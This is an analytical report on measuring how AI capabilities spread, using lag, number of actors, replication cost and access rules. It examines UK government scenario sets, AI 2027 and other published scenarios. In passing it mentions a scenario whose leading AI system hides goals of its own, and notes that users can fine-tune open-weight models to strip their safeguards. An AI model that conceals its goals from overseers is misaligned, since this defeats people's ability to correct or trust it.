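# Measuring capability diffusion as a variable in AI scenario sets

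## What a scenario set is and what capability diffusion means in one

A scenario set is a group of contrasting descriptions of the future, built from the same uncertainties and meant to be used together. Governments, companies and research groups write them to plan for things they cannot predict, and several have now written them about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the AI sets vary how widely advanced capabilities have spread. For example, a couple of companies might hold the strongest systems in one future, while anyone can download something nearly as good in another. Capability diffusion is the movement of a given AI capability from the first actor that has it to others. It is much harder to measure than to describe, but planners need to measure it to know which of the futures the world is moving towards.

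### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) say a clear forecast needs an event defined well enough that people can later settle whether it occurred, and a probability stated as a number. "There is an 80% chance that by the end of next year anyone can download a model as good as today's best" comes close, once "as good as" is defined.

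A scenario carries no probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures that the UK government's science advisers wrote for policymakers, leaves likelihood out of its scope. It says the real future will contain elements of each scenario and may pass from one into another. So nobody can score a scenario as right or wrong, as they would a forecast. Users can instead stress-test a policy, which means taking it through each future to see where it fails. For example, a law that obliges the makers of the strongest AI systems to screen their customers may work well where three companies sell access through their own servers, but it misses most of the people it was meant for where the same ability sits in a file on thousands of private computers.

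Scenarios can also be preferable to forecasts over long horizons. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the same office, points out that most forecasting models extend past trends under fixed assumptions about how the system works, and those assumptions go out of date over time. Forecasters can still assign a probability to any part of a scenario that is defined precisely enough.

### From uncertainties to axes

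The usual procedure starts with a long list of factors that might shape the future in question. Participants place each factor on a grid according to how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Factors that are important and fairly certain call for action now. Those that are important and highly uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and participants build the scenarios from them.

Each critical uncertainty then becomes an axis between two opposite outcomes that are extreme but still plausible by the chosen year. One end need not be good and the other bad. One axis in the toolkit runs from high and steady productivity growth to low and fluctuating productivity. Axes should be independent, since two that always move together give the set only one source of contrast. The most common design crosses two axes to give four scenarios.

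Adding axes multiplies the combinations, and many of them make no sense. Morphological analysis lists them all and discards the incoherent ones. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, describes the central step as comparing every possible value with every other, two at a time, to judge only whether the pair can coexist, not whether one causes the other.

Suppose a scenario set has three axes. Progress at the leading edge of AI is slow or fast. Diffusion is narrow or wide, where "wide" means that anyone can download a model nearly as capable as the best. Release rules are strict or loose, where "strict" means that governments ban the publication of such models and enforce the ban successfully. Two values on each of three axes give eight combinations.

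| Progress | Diffusion | Release rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Narrow | Strict | Keep |
| Slow | Narrow | Loose | Keep |
| Slow | Wide | Strict | Strike out |
| Slow | Wide | Loose | Keep |
| Fast | Narrow | Strict | Keep |
| Fast | Narrow | Loose | Keep |
| Fast | Wide | Strict | Strike out |
| Fast | Wide | Loose | Depends on what "close" means |

Wide diffusion and strict rules contradict each other by definition, so ruling out that one pair removes two combinations. Narrow diffusion under loose rules remains possible because developers may choose not to publish.

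Whether to strike out the last row, on the ground that copies cannot stay close to a fast-moving leader, depends on how closeness is measured. If "close" means three months behind, a follower can stay close however fast the leader moves. If it means a small difference in ability, a follower can fall out of range without slowing down, because a faster leader makes more progress in the same three months. Ritchey counts this sort of discovery among the benefits of the method and calls it "garbage detection", because checking concepts against each other exposes the badly defined ones. He also distinguishes three grounds for striking out a pair: it is a contradiction in terms, it is implausible on the evidence, or it violates a norm. An analyst who uses a norm should label it as one.

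Checking values in pairs makes larger problems manageable. In Ritchey's example, seven variables with six values each yield 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs of values (21 pairs of variables, with 36 pairs of values in each). Checking those pairs typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. For its first AI scenario set, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations from five axes, cut them to 13, and had experts vote for a final five.

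### Models, access and tiers

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current ones learn how to do so from data. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. "Open source" is a stricter term that usually also covers the code and training data, among other things, though people disagree about exactly what it requires. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

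The difference matters because the owner of an API keeps control of the service and can charge for it, refuse a customer, or change the safeguards at any time. An owner who publishes a file loses that control on the day of publication, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Compute is an input, so it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Researchers measure capability more directly with benchmarks, which are standard tests on a fixed set of tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score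 per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date. A developer may finish a model months before releasing it, so anyone describing the frontier has to specify whether unreleased systems count. A capability tier is a stated level of ability that a system must reach to be counted, such as a benchmark score or success at a particular task.

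### One capability, four measures

Suppose a system reaches the tier if it can rewrite a company's old accounting program in a modern programming language, without human help, so that the new version passes the company's own tests in at least eight out of ten attempts. The firms, dates and sums that follow are invented.

In January, firm A has a model that can do this. It uses the model in-house until April, then opens it to business customers it has approved. In July, after spending about $200 million each, firms B and C also have models that can do it, and they sell the service to anyone with a payment card. In November, firm D publishes the weights of another model that can do it. From then on, a newcomer can rent hardware for a few thousand dollars a month instead of training a model.

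Four measures describe what happened:

- **Lag** is the time between the first system to reach the tier and the first system of another group to reach it: six months for rival firms, ten for downloadable models.
- **The number of actors** is how many have the capability at a given date, which here means one developer in January, three in July and four in November.
- **Replication cost** is what a later actor must spend to obtain a capability that already exists, and it falls from $200 million to the price of the hardware.
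- **The access regime** is the set of rules that decide who may use a system, in what form and when: approved customers in April, the paying public in July, and everybody, without a gatekeeper, in November.

Even in this simple example, the values depend on how we define the measures. Measuring the lags from firm A's release in April shortens them to three and seven months. If we count everyone who holds a copy of D's model, the number of actors rises from four to thousands. Counting the people who use the model would measure adoption rather than the ability to use it.

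In this first year all the measures move in the same direction, but they can diverge. Suppose that in the following January firm A reaches a harder tier, and five rivals match it within four months because hardware is cheaper and former employees have brought the methods with them. None of the six publishes its weights. Their governments, alarmed by what the systems can do, restrict the service to vetted customers. Compared with the year before, the lag between firms is shorter, there are more actors and replication costs less, yet an ordinary company that could buy the earlier capability in July cannot get this one at all. A single axis from "narrow" to "wide" cannot represent that world well. The UK set for 2030 nevertheless puts concentration, price and the openness of models on one five-point scale.

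The cost side of the case follows a mechanism that Pilz and colleagues set out formally. Let *i* be the money an actor spends on training compute. A function *f<sub>h</sub>* turns money into operations and depends on hardware prices, and a function *f<sub>a</sub>* turns operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Performance is then

*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)),

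and an actor has "Capability X" once *p* passes a fixed threshold. Both functions improve with time. A large investor therefore crosses the threshold first, a company with a moderate budget later, and in the end an individual. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements raise what the large investor gets for its money, so it has usually moved on to something new by the time the others arrive. Capability X diffuses and the leader keeps its lead. This is why the sentence "AI is diffusing" has no truth value until somebody names the tier.

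In its simple form, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that actors have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions, and the third matters most here. Actors can skip the training cost by using an API, by using published weights, as D's publication allowed in November, or by stealing a model.

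Wider diffusion alone does not determine whether a future is safer or more dangerous. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the effects of publishing weights, distinguishes the advantage of privileged actors over constrained ones from the total capability in circulation. Publication can shrink that advantage while making both defenders and attackers more capable. Weights also take time to become of much use, since the new owner has to combine them with computing power, data, staff and working routines.

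### Distance in months and distance in ability

Lag is closely related to the capability gap, which is the difference between two groups on the same date, measured in points on a scale. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Both figures describe the same distance, but the number of points per month of lag changes with the speed of progress.

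*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries and illustrates how much the lag in months can vary for the same capability gap. At full speed, the leader in the model needs about 15 months for the first half of a capability scale and about 3 for the second half. A follower half a scale behind is therefore 15 months behind if the leader is at the midpoint, and 3 months behind if the leader has reached the top. The model separately tracks catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to draw level with a leader who has stopped. A follower with a lag of six months needs twelve to catch up, because it has been learning mostly from the leader and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If both sides then pause for two years while their stocks of chips keep growing, the gap stays the same and the catch-up time falls to under six months.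 The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the specific numbers of months carry little weight, but the distinction between lag and catch-up time doesn't depend on them. A scenario that gives only a six-month lag leaves out the catch-up time, which a negotiator would want to know.

### What makes a variable operational

A variable in a scenario set is operational if people can observe its value, two people given the same evidence assign it the same value, and a different value would change what a user of the scenarios does.

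Agreement between coders is hard to get because published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary a great deal. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not publicly accessible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, longer than its general figure from May. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a scenario set drew the line between "narrow" and "wide" diffusion at seven months, a threshold chosen here only for illustration, a coder using public benchmarks would call the present wide and one using private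 benchmarks would call it narrow, and both would be applying the threshold correctly. The set therefore needs a rule that specifies the tier, the test, the groups being compared and the event from which the lag is measured.

Outsiders can see release dates, prices and published weights, but they mostly cannot see when a company finished a model it has not announced, or what the model cost. Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019. Pilz and colleagues note that it published almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 four years later. Replication cost will therefore often be an estimate, and a coder should record it as one.

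*Dimensionalizing forecast value*, a forum post on when forecasts change minds, offers a good test of a variable's usefulness, which is whether it maps cleanly to an action. Lag often does. Pilz and colleagues argue that protection against a harmful capability depends on the time between its discovery by a large developer and its arrival in the hands of malicious or irresponsible people. A hospital group that needs nine months to replace vulnerable software can keep to its schedule if that interval is a year, but must do something else if it is four months. Its plans would be the same whether forty or fifty companies ran a model that anyone can download.

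These requirements can conflict. Two coders will readily agree on a model's download count, but few decisions depend on it. Knowing whether a hostile state has secretly trained a model of the same tier would affect many decisions, but coders cannot assign a value to that variable using only public evidence.

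## How the UK government's 2030 scenarios score distribution and access

The UK Government Office for Science has published two sets of five scenarios for 2030, in which officials scored how widely AI had spread on a scale from 1 to 5. They built the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, in 2023 and published it in April 2025. Its successor, *AI Scenarios 2030*, appeared in June 2026. Each score comes with a narrative, which usually supports little more than a rough ranking of the scenarios. In the 2026 set, the office gives one scenario two different scores, and it scores another as having the narrowest spread of AI, although the spread in a third looks narrower on most counts.

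### From 27 uncertainties to five futures

The office produced the 2023 set quickly, to feed into the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government. Desk research and workshops produced 27 "sub-uncertainties", such as how far AI systems will act without supervision and whether developers will run short of training data. The office grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

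The scenarios are built on five axes, each with two extreme outcomes. The office cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 by comparing the outcomes in pairs, as Ritchey recommends. By this report's count, that takes 40 comparisons, because there are ten pairs of axes and four pairs of outcomes for each. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and interesting. Because they voted on that basis, the number of scenarios with a given access score doesn't show how likely they thought that outcome was.

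The office calls its two-outcome axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and says it restored the detail in the narratives. The scores on four of the axes also reflect that detail and include 2s, 3s and 4s, but on access the five scenarios score 5, 1, 5, 1 and 1.

### What the 2023 axis bundled together

The Government Office for Science's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI* (October 2023), lists access and ownership as separate factors that will shape the risks. The scenario set combines them with "constraints" on a single axis, which covers seven sub-uncertainties: market structure, access, closed versus open source models, system design, investment, the supply of data and other inputs, and limits on compute.

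| | Controlled access (scored 1) | Open access (scored 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the systems | Mainly big technology companies | More small start-ups and open source developers |
| How others use them | Through a central service and an API | More often on their own machines |
| Investment per model | Higher | Lower |
| Compute required | Higher | Lower |
| Supply of data, chips and algorithms | Constrained | Unconstrained |

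A single score works if these rows move together, but in the office's narratives they often don't. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scores 5, conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips and only the big laboratories can afford what is left. That puts the last row firmly at the controlled end. The shortage also causes the openness, because it pushes open source researchers towards systems that need less compute, and in the late 2020s those systems overtake the laboratories' own. The laboratories need a few weeks to catch up, so closed developers lag behind open ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

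"AI 'Wild West'" also scores 5. In it, big laboratories compete with start-ups and open source developers in many countries, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. This description is mainly about the number of suppliers. The office does not specify whether anyone can download the strongest systems, which is the central feature of the other scenario that scores 5. The difference might not matter to a business looking for a supplier, but a government trying to withdraw a dangerous model would have a much better chance if the model ran on a company's servers than if anyone could download it.

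The three scenarios that score 1 differ as well:

- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology giants dominate, smaller developers cannot afford the data or compute, and users reach the systems only through tightly controlled software.
- In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one large company has what it describes as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that equals people at most cognitive tasks. The company keeps the weights private but sells access at a price most people can afford. Open source developers are nowhere near it.
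- In "AI Disappoints", the big laboratories still lead, but their progress has stalled and open source developers have room to catch up.

Open source developers are far behind in one of these worlds and gaining ground in another, and the score is the same.

In an even clearer case from the office's list of "wildcards", outcomes it considers possible but unlikely by 2030, hackers breach the leading AI company and its models become public. Anyone with enough skill and hardware could then run a frontier system, yet the investment behind each model, the compute it needs and the supply of chips would be the same as the day before. Only two of the table's five rows would be relevant to the change.

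The bundle was also awkward to use in public workshops, which the office commissioned with 32 people. For an exercise on priorities, the office replaced the axis with "constraints", meaning things that could slow AI development, including regulation and laws. It did this so that participants could discuss regulation, which the original axis left out. Participants treated constraints largely as a means to safety, so we can learn very little from their answers about how open they would like AI to be.

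### What changed in 2026

For the June 2026 set, the Government Office for Science broadly kept the five uncertainties but made some changes after peer review. It moved constraints to the capability axis because it judged that they correlate more directly with capability. It also split labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs, which brought the number of axes to six. It renamed "Ownership, access and constraints" to "Distribution and model access".

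Moving constraints was an improvement because a chip shortage that slows everyone no longer automatically counts as a loss of access. The separation cannot be complete, though, since people need compute to run models as well as to train them. In the "Augmented Growth" scenario, a compute shortage limits who can use the most capable systems, and the office discusses this under distribution, which seems right.

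The argument for splitting adoption applies equally to distribution, but the office did not apply it there. The renamed axis still combines market structure, access and cost, open versus closed weights, and capital. A score of 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed systems far outperform open ones, and high costs and restricted releases keep the public from using frontier systems. A score of 5 means that many companies and countries compete, open and closed systems are about equally capable, and everyone can afford and obtain the best ones.

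The office warns that scores of 1 and 5 mark the range of plausible outcomes for 2030, not absolute limits, and that users should read them relative to the present. However, it does not score the present. It reports that a few US companies dominate frontier development, alongside the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which sounds like a 1 or a 2. It also reports that an open-weight model matches a closed one after about three months, which sounds more like a 4 or a 5. Readers therefore can't tell whether a scenario with a score of 3 is more open than 2026.

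A scenario axis is supposed to be highly uncertain, which raises another difficulty with using concentration as one. The office expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, and lists this among its key findings. It also expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become commodities, available from many suppliers. Both expectations can be correct because they concern different capability tiers, but the axis has only one score per scenario, so a user has to guess which tier it describes. The office specifies the most capable general-purpose systems for the capability axis, but for the other axes it also considers models behind the frontier, without specifying how far behind.

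### What the five scores describe

The table condenses what the office writes under "Distribution and model access" for each scenario, with a few details from the scenario summaries.

| Scenario | Score | Firms | States | Price | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Many start-ups collapse in a 2028 market correction; large companies survive | The US keeps a narrow lead, but conditions favour China | Competition makes AI widely affordable | The gap between open and closed systems has narrowed |
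| Open Frontier | 5 | Many compete, with US, European and Chinese providers | China sets the standards in most regions | Competition keeps prices affordable | The gap has narrowed significantly; most applications do not need closed systems |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several US companies lead | The US government steers the leading companies without owning them | Not stated | Open-weight systems have partly narrowed the gap |
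| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two US companies hold nearly all the market | The US government steers the leading companies without owning them | Affordable for most uses, very expensive for some research | Open-weight systems are about 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | 2 | The leading US companies form a single public-private partnership | The partnership controls access; China has nationalised its AI sector and is catching up | Relatively affordable | Notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight systems |

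Price hardly distinguishes the scenarios. The office describes AI as affordable, with minor qualifications, in four of the five, including those that score 1 and 5. High cost is part of the definition of a 1, but in Transformation Economy it matters only for certain uses, such as compute-intensive research. In that scenario, an AI system that replaces a worker costs much less than the worker.

State control does not seem to affect the score either. The office describes the US government's position in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy in almost the same words, but the scores are 3 and 1. The definitions of 1 and 5 cover how many countries are at the frontier but not whether a government or a company decides who may use the systems. In Take-Off, that decision determines almost everything about access.

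Take-Off is hard to place. It scores 2 and Transformation Economy scores 1, even though access is narrower in Take-Off in several ways. In Take-Off, the US government has the newest systems to itself at first. Several months later it gives limited access to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the public gets the systems several months after that. Overall, the public is about six months behind the frontier. In Transformation Economy, two companies sell the leading systems and most users rely on them, so people can buy the best available AI. Take-Off also has only one leading supplier, a partnership, and is the only one of the two scenarios in which developers have stopped publishing weights.

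The order could be defended because China is close behind in Take-Off, whereas some of the US and Chinese competitors in Transformation Economy have already collapsed. The office may have given more weight to having a second country near the frontier, but it doesn't explain the order or assign weights to the parts of the axis. In an annex comparing the two sets of scenarios, it explains why Take-Off has lower scores for safety and cooperation than its predecessor, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, but doesn't mention that the score for access rose from 1 to 2.

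The two figures in months cannot be compared because they measure different things. The 18 months in Transformation Economy is how far other developers' open-weight systems trail the leaders. The six months in Take-Off is how long the public waits for systems that already exist but that their owner is holding back. The owner could end that wait immediately by releasing the systems, but only publishing the leaders' own weights would immediately end the 18-month lag. A planner who listed both figures as "lag" would draw the meaningless conclusion that Take-Off is three times as open as Transformation Economy.

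Slow Burn has two different scores for distribution. The score is 3 in the narrative and about 3 in the published description of the chart. In the annex, however, the Government Office for Science writes that it changed access "from 1 to 2" compared with AI Disappoints, because open-weight systems would probably stay reasonably accessible. The PDF edition contains the same two numbers, so the discrepancy did not arise when someone converted the document into a web page. Most likely the office revised the score late and forgot to update the annex. The more important problem for measurement is that a careful reader could not work out the right score from the description. The office defines only 1 and 5, and a world in which the gap "has narrowed" and prices are low fits a 2, a 3 or even a 4.

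### Links to capability, security and cooperation

The Government Office for Science wants axes to be independent, but in both scenario sets it lists which outcomes on the other axes fit best with each axis. Distribution is linked to most of the others.

The 2023 set paired high capability with controlled access because its experts expected high capability to require large amounts of compute and data that only big companies could afford. It paired slow progress with open access because followers would have time to catch up. The office keeps both links in 2026 but is less sure of them, noting that the gap between open and closed models has shortened recently despite rapid progress. It adds that scarce hardware can concentrate development in a few rich companies by raising costs, but can also let open-weight developers catch up if it stalls those companies. The office also notes that a six-month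 lag matters less when progress is slow, because the same lag then means a smaller gap in ability.

The 2023 scores did not closely link higher capability with more restricted access. One scenario combined top capability with open access, and another combined the lowest capability with controlled access. The 2026 scores show the link more closely. The only scenario that scores 5 for distribution scores 1 for capability, and no scenario has both high capability and wide distribution.

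The office gives reasons why wider access could lower or raise security. Closed models have more safeguards. Open-weight models are harder to monitor, and users can remove their safeguards by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on new data. But outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly, through more red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and more research into how the models work internally. The office still concludes in both sets that wider access fits best with lower security.

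In the 2023 set, openness and poor safety were so closely linked that one of the axes was nearly redundant. The two open scenarios scored 1 and 2 for safety, and the three controlled ones scored 5, 4 and 4. If a department tests a policy against that set and it fails in both open scenarios, the department cannot tell whether openness or poor safety caused the failure. The 2026 set separates the two better, because Take-Off scores low on both distribution (2) and security (1). Its security score is low because the leading system itself is the danger, having developed goals of its own that it hides. The set still has no scenario with very wide distribution and good security.

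The link to cooperation is the weakest of the three. In 2023 the experts reasoned that countries find it hard to cooperate if access is uncontrolled. In 2026 the office still pairs wider distribution with lower cooperation, but the reason it gives alongside the claim is that lower compute and data needs would let open source developers compete nearer the frontier. That explains wider distribution but has no obvious bearing on cooperation. The office gives a better reason elsewhere in the evidence base, where it writes that the spread of open source models weakens central control and undermines governance standards. The scores do not follow the claimed pattern either. Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the two scenarios with the narrowest distribution, both score 1 for cooperation, while Open Frontier scores 2. Five scenarios chosen for contrast cannot refute a general tendency, but they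 can show that the office did not treat it as a rule.

In 2023 the office's experts associated high use with controlled access, because large companies are good at getting people to adopt their products. But by 2026 the office associated high adoption with wide distribution, because businesses can adapt open-weight models cheaply, though it added that adoption could also be very high in a concentrated market. Both arguments are plausible, which is a good reason to measure adoption and access separately rather than infer one from the other.

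### What a reader could code from the text

A coder might try to fill in the lag, the number of actors, the replication cost and the access regime for each scenario using only the 2026 narratives.

The access regime is easiest to code in Take-Off, which states that the US government gets access first, then its allies, then the public. Two coders would probably record the same sequence, but they might disagree about the lag for the United Kingdom, since the British government gets limited access several months before British companies do. Transformation Economy is also fairly clear, with closed systems on general sale and weaker open-weight ones available for download. For the other three scenarios, a coder could record that both closed and open-weight systems exist but would learn little about who may use the best ones and on what terms. The scenarios exclude new UK government policy by design,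 so that officials can test their own ideas against them. The access rules in the text are therefore those of companies and foreign governments.

The office gives an exact number of leading developers in two scenarios, with two companies in Transformation Economy and one partnership in Take-Off. For the others it uses "several" and "many", which is enough to rank the scenarios but not to decide whether five developers would count as several or many. The office also does not define how capable a developer must be to count as "at the frontier", so even the exact numbers depend on a capability tier that the coder would have to supply.

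Transformation Economy is the only scenario that gives a figure for the lag of open-weight systems, at 18 months. The others describe the gap only relative to an earlier one, as "narrowed", "partially narrowed" or "narrowed significantly". If the starting point is the office's own estimate of about three months, a significant narrowing would leave a lag of weeks. No current method could measure that reliably, given that published estimates of the present lag range from 3 to 12 months. The office may instead have meant that the difference in ability shrank, or that the gap widened before it narrowed, and the wording doesn't show which. The 18-month figure is also ambiguous, because the office names no test and doesn't specify whether the lag is counted from when a company finishes a model or when it releases one.

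The scenarios do not include the cost of replicating a leading system. The office expects the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and in Transformation Economy only two companies can afford the runs that leading systems require. Both statements concern what a leader pays. A follower who copies a known method, or trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may pay far less, and the size of that difference would determine whether the two companies keep their position.

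A coder could therefore defensibly rank the scenarios by number of developers and by openness, and fill in a few exact values. How useful the result would be depends on who uses it. The Government Office for Science says that a three-month lag still matters in a race between developers but "for societal adoption is almost nothing". A defence ministry and a business department could agree on every fact about Open Frontier and still want different scores for it. When the health department adapted the 2026 set, it redefined access as the infrastructure and capability to deploy AI at scale.

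## How other published scenario sets handle leads, lags and control

Other AI scenario sets rarely include scores like the UK government's. Some give a lead in months or use a threshold that a future either passes or doesn't, while others use only a word such as "centralised". They also differ on whether the spread of AI is a starting assumption or a result of other events.

### Six sets side by side

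The most detailed of the published sets is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional US company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, to build superhuman AI. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) retells the story with a smaller lead for OpenBrain. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, describes eight scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a pair of scenarios from a US developer of closed models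 that competes in the race it describes.

| Set | Who counts | What the authors measure | Form of the values | Input or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The leading US firm, its US rivals and China's leading firm | Lead, share of the world's AI compute, speed of AI research | Numbers | Assumed at the start, then an outcome of theft, chip supply and policy |
| Veld | Three US firms and one Chinese firm; later, any government with enough compute | Lead, then who holds the weights | Months, then description | The lead is an input; the later spread is an outcome |
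| Özcan and colleagues | Leading developers, the US and China, and anyone who can download a model | Two leads and the scale of open-weight models | Yes or no, then a position on a rough axis | An input to the method, often an outcome in the stories |
| Pavel and colleagues | Developers of AGI and the countries they strengthen | Whether development is centralised | Labels | Input |
| Hobbs and colleagues | AI systems in general | How far AI progresses | Four ordered scenarios | Neither: the scenarios vary progress |
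| Anthropic | The US and its allies, and China | Lead, adoption at home, distribution abroad | Months for the lead, description for the rest | Outcome of policy |

The OECD set is the least useful for diffusion. The OECD describes its scenarios as ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, so a user interested in who has the resulting systems must add that separately. The OECD did draw on its AI Capability Indicators, which might help a user choose a capability tier.

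### How the lead changes in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project assumes that in late 2025 OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. China's government then begins to pool the country's AI research under DeepCent. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

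AI 2027 also gives each side a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster its algorithms improve than they would without help from AI. In August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. OpenBrain's was 10 in June, so DeepCent reached that level two months later, which is what a two-month lag should mean. Few scenario sets give readers enough information to make this kind of check.

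The multipliers also show that DeepCent is further behind than before in one important sense. A rough calculation, made here and not by the authors, compares how much OpenBrain achieves during its lead. In mid-2026 its multiplier is between about 1.5 and 2, so a six-month lead contains nine to twelve months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary human rate. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead contains somewhere between 20 and 50 months of it. The lag has fallen by two-thirds while the gap in algorithms has probably doubled or more. (The calculation leaves out progress from extra compute, which normally accounts for about half of the total.)

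DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace in August and is still two months behind in October, which is possible because OpenBrain is accelerating. Someone who coded only the lag in months would record no change over autumn 2027, when the capability gap is growing fastest.

The size of the US lead in compute depends heavily on whether countries or companies are compared. In August 2027, US companies together have 70% of the world's AI-relevant compute and China has 10%, a ratio of seven to one. But OpenBrain has only 20%, and DeepCent uses almost all of China's share, so the ratio between the two leading projects is about two to one. The White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to transfer other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50% but leave the US total unchanged, so figures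 broken down only by country would not show the large increase in concentration.

The public's position is much harder to code. An open-weight model matches OpenBrain's previous public model in early 2026, but AI 2027 gives no later figure for open-weight models before the story splits into its two endings. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and its successor Agent-3 in-house, then releases a cheaper and weaker version called Agent-3-mini in July 2027. A month later, allied governments get limited API access to some copies of Agent-3. The UK had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it never applied because OpenBrain counted only external releases as deployment. A lead measured in months does not capture these access rules.

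### Thresholds that miss the action

The Centre for Future Generations used a more systematic method. Its staff listed 25 factors, kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and most independent of each other, and treated each as a yes-or-no question. Three of the nine concern diffusion:

- **Narrow US margin over China:** the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
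- **Clear front-runner:** one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- **Powerful open-weight models:** anyone can download the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Two coders would agree on these more often than on whether a world deserves a 2 or a 3 for access. However, the one-year line is too coarse to capture how the lead over China changes in *AI 2027*. The lead stays under a year throughout, from the initial three to nine months, through the theft, to the final two months, and there is never a clear front-runner.

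The centre also defined the US margin in two conflicting ways. It uses the definition above in its list of factors, but when explaining which combinations it discarded, it defines a "narrow" margin as a US lead of at least a year. The difference matters because one discarded combination is a clear front-runner and a narrow US margin in a world without an international agreement on AI safety. Under the first definition, the exclusion mostly makes sense, since a US company a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. Under the second, the centre would have excluded the most obvious way to have a front-runner. The second wording is most likely a mistake.

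Even the sensible definition excludes a future that a planner might want, in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone. There would be a clear front-runner, and the leading US developer would count as "less than a year ahead" of China because it would be behind. The centre's explanation doesn't cover this case. Adding "China leads" as a third answer would have kept it.

The centre also deliberately left out a future in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted this future because futures with misuse seemed more useful to policymakers and the set had to stay small, "not because it is unlikely". The choice ties openness to misuse, much as the UK's 2023 set tied openness to poor safety. "A Bright Winter", one of the endings Özcan and colleagues wrote, does contain open models that do little harm, but developers in it publish mainly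 older models and small ones that run on a phone or laptop.

The finished set loses much of the precision. Özcan and colleagues chart the five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, dimensions they call "not precisely defined". The centre did make yearly estimates of the largest training run and the automation of AI research for each scenario. These estimates describe how far the frontier has moved but don't show how many people can reach it.

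RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) relies on the labels "centralised" and "decentralised" to describe AGI development. In its "Cold War 2" scenario, decentralised development could empower US rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development might empower the United States while others trail behind. These labels suit readers interested in the balance of power, because a second superpower with AGI would be a large change for them. But a small business might see little difference between one supplier and two, and would be unlikely to call either world decentralised.

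### Diffusion as an input, an outcome or a choice

A scenario set can treat the lag as an input, which is fixed before the story begins, or as an outcome, which follows from the rest of the story. Which one a planner needs depends on what the planner controls. A hospital can't influence how quickly rivals copy a frontier model, so it needs scenarios in which the lag is already set as short or long. An official who decides on chip exports wants to know how the decision would change the lag, and so needs a set that treats the lag as an outcome.

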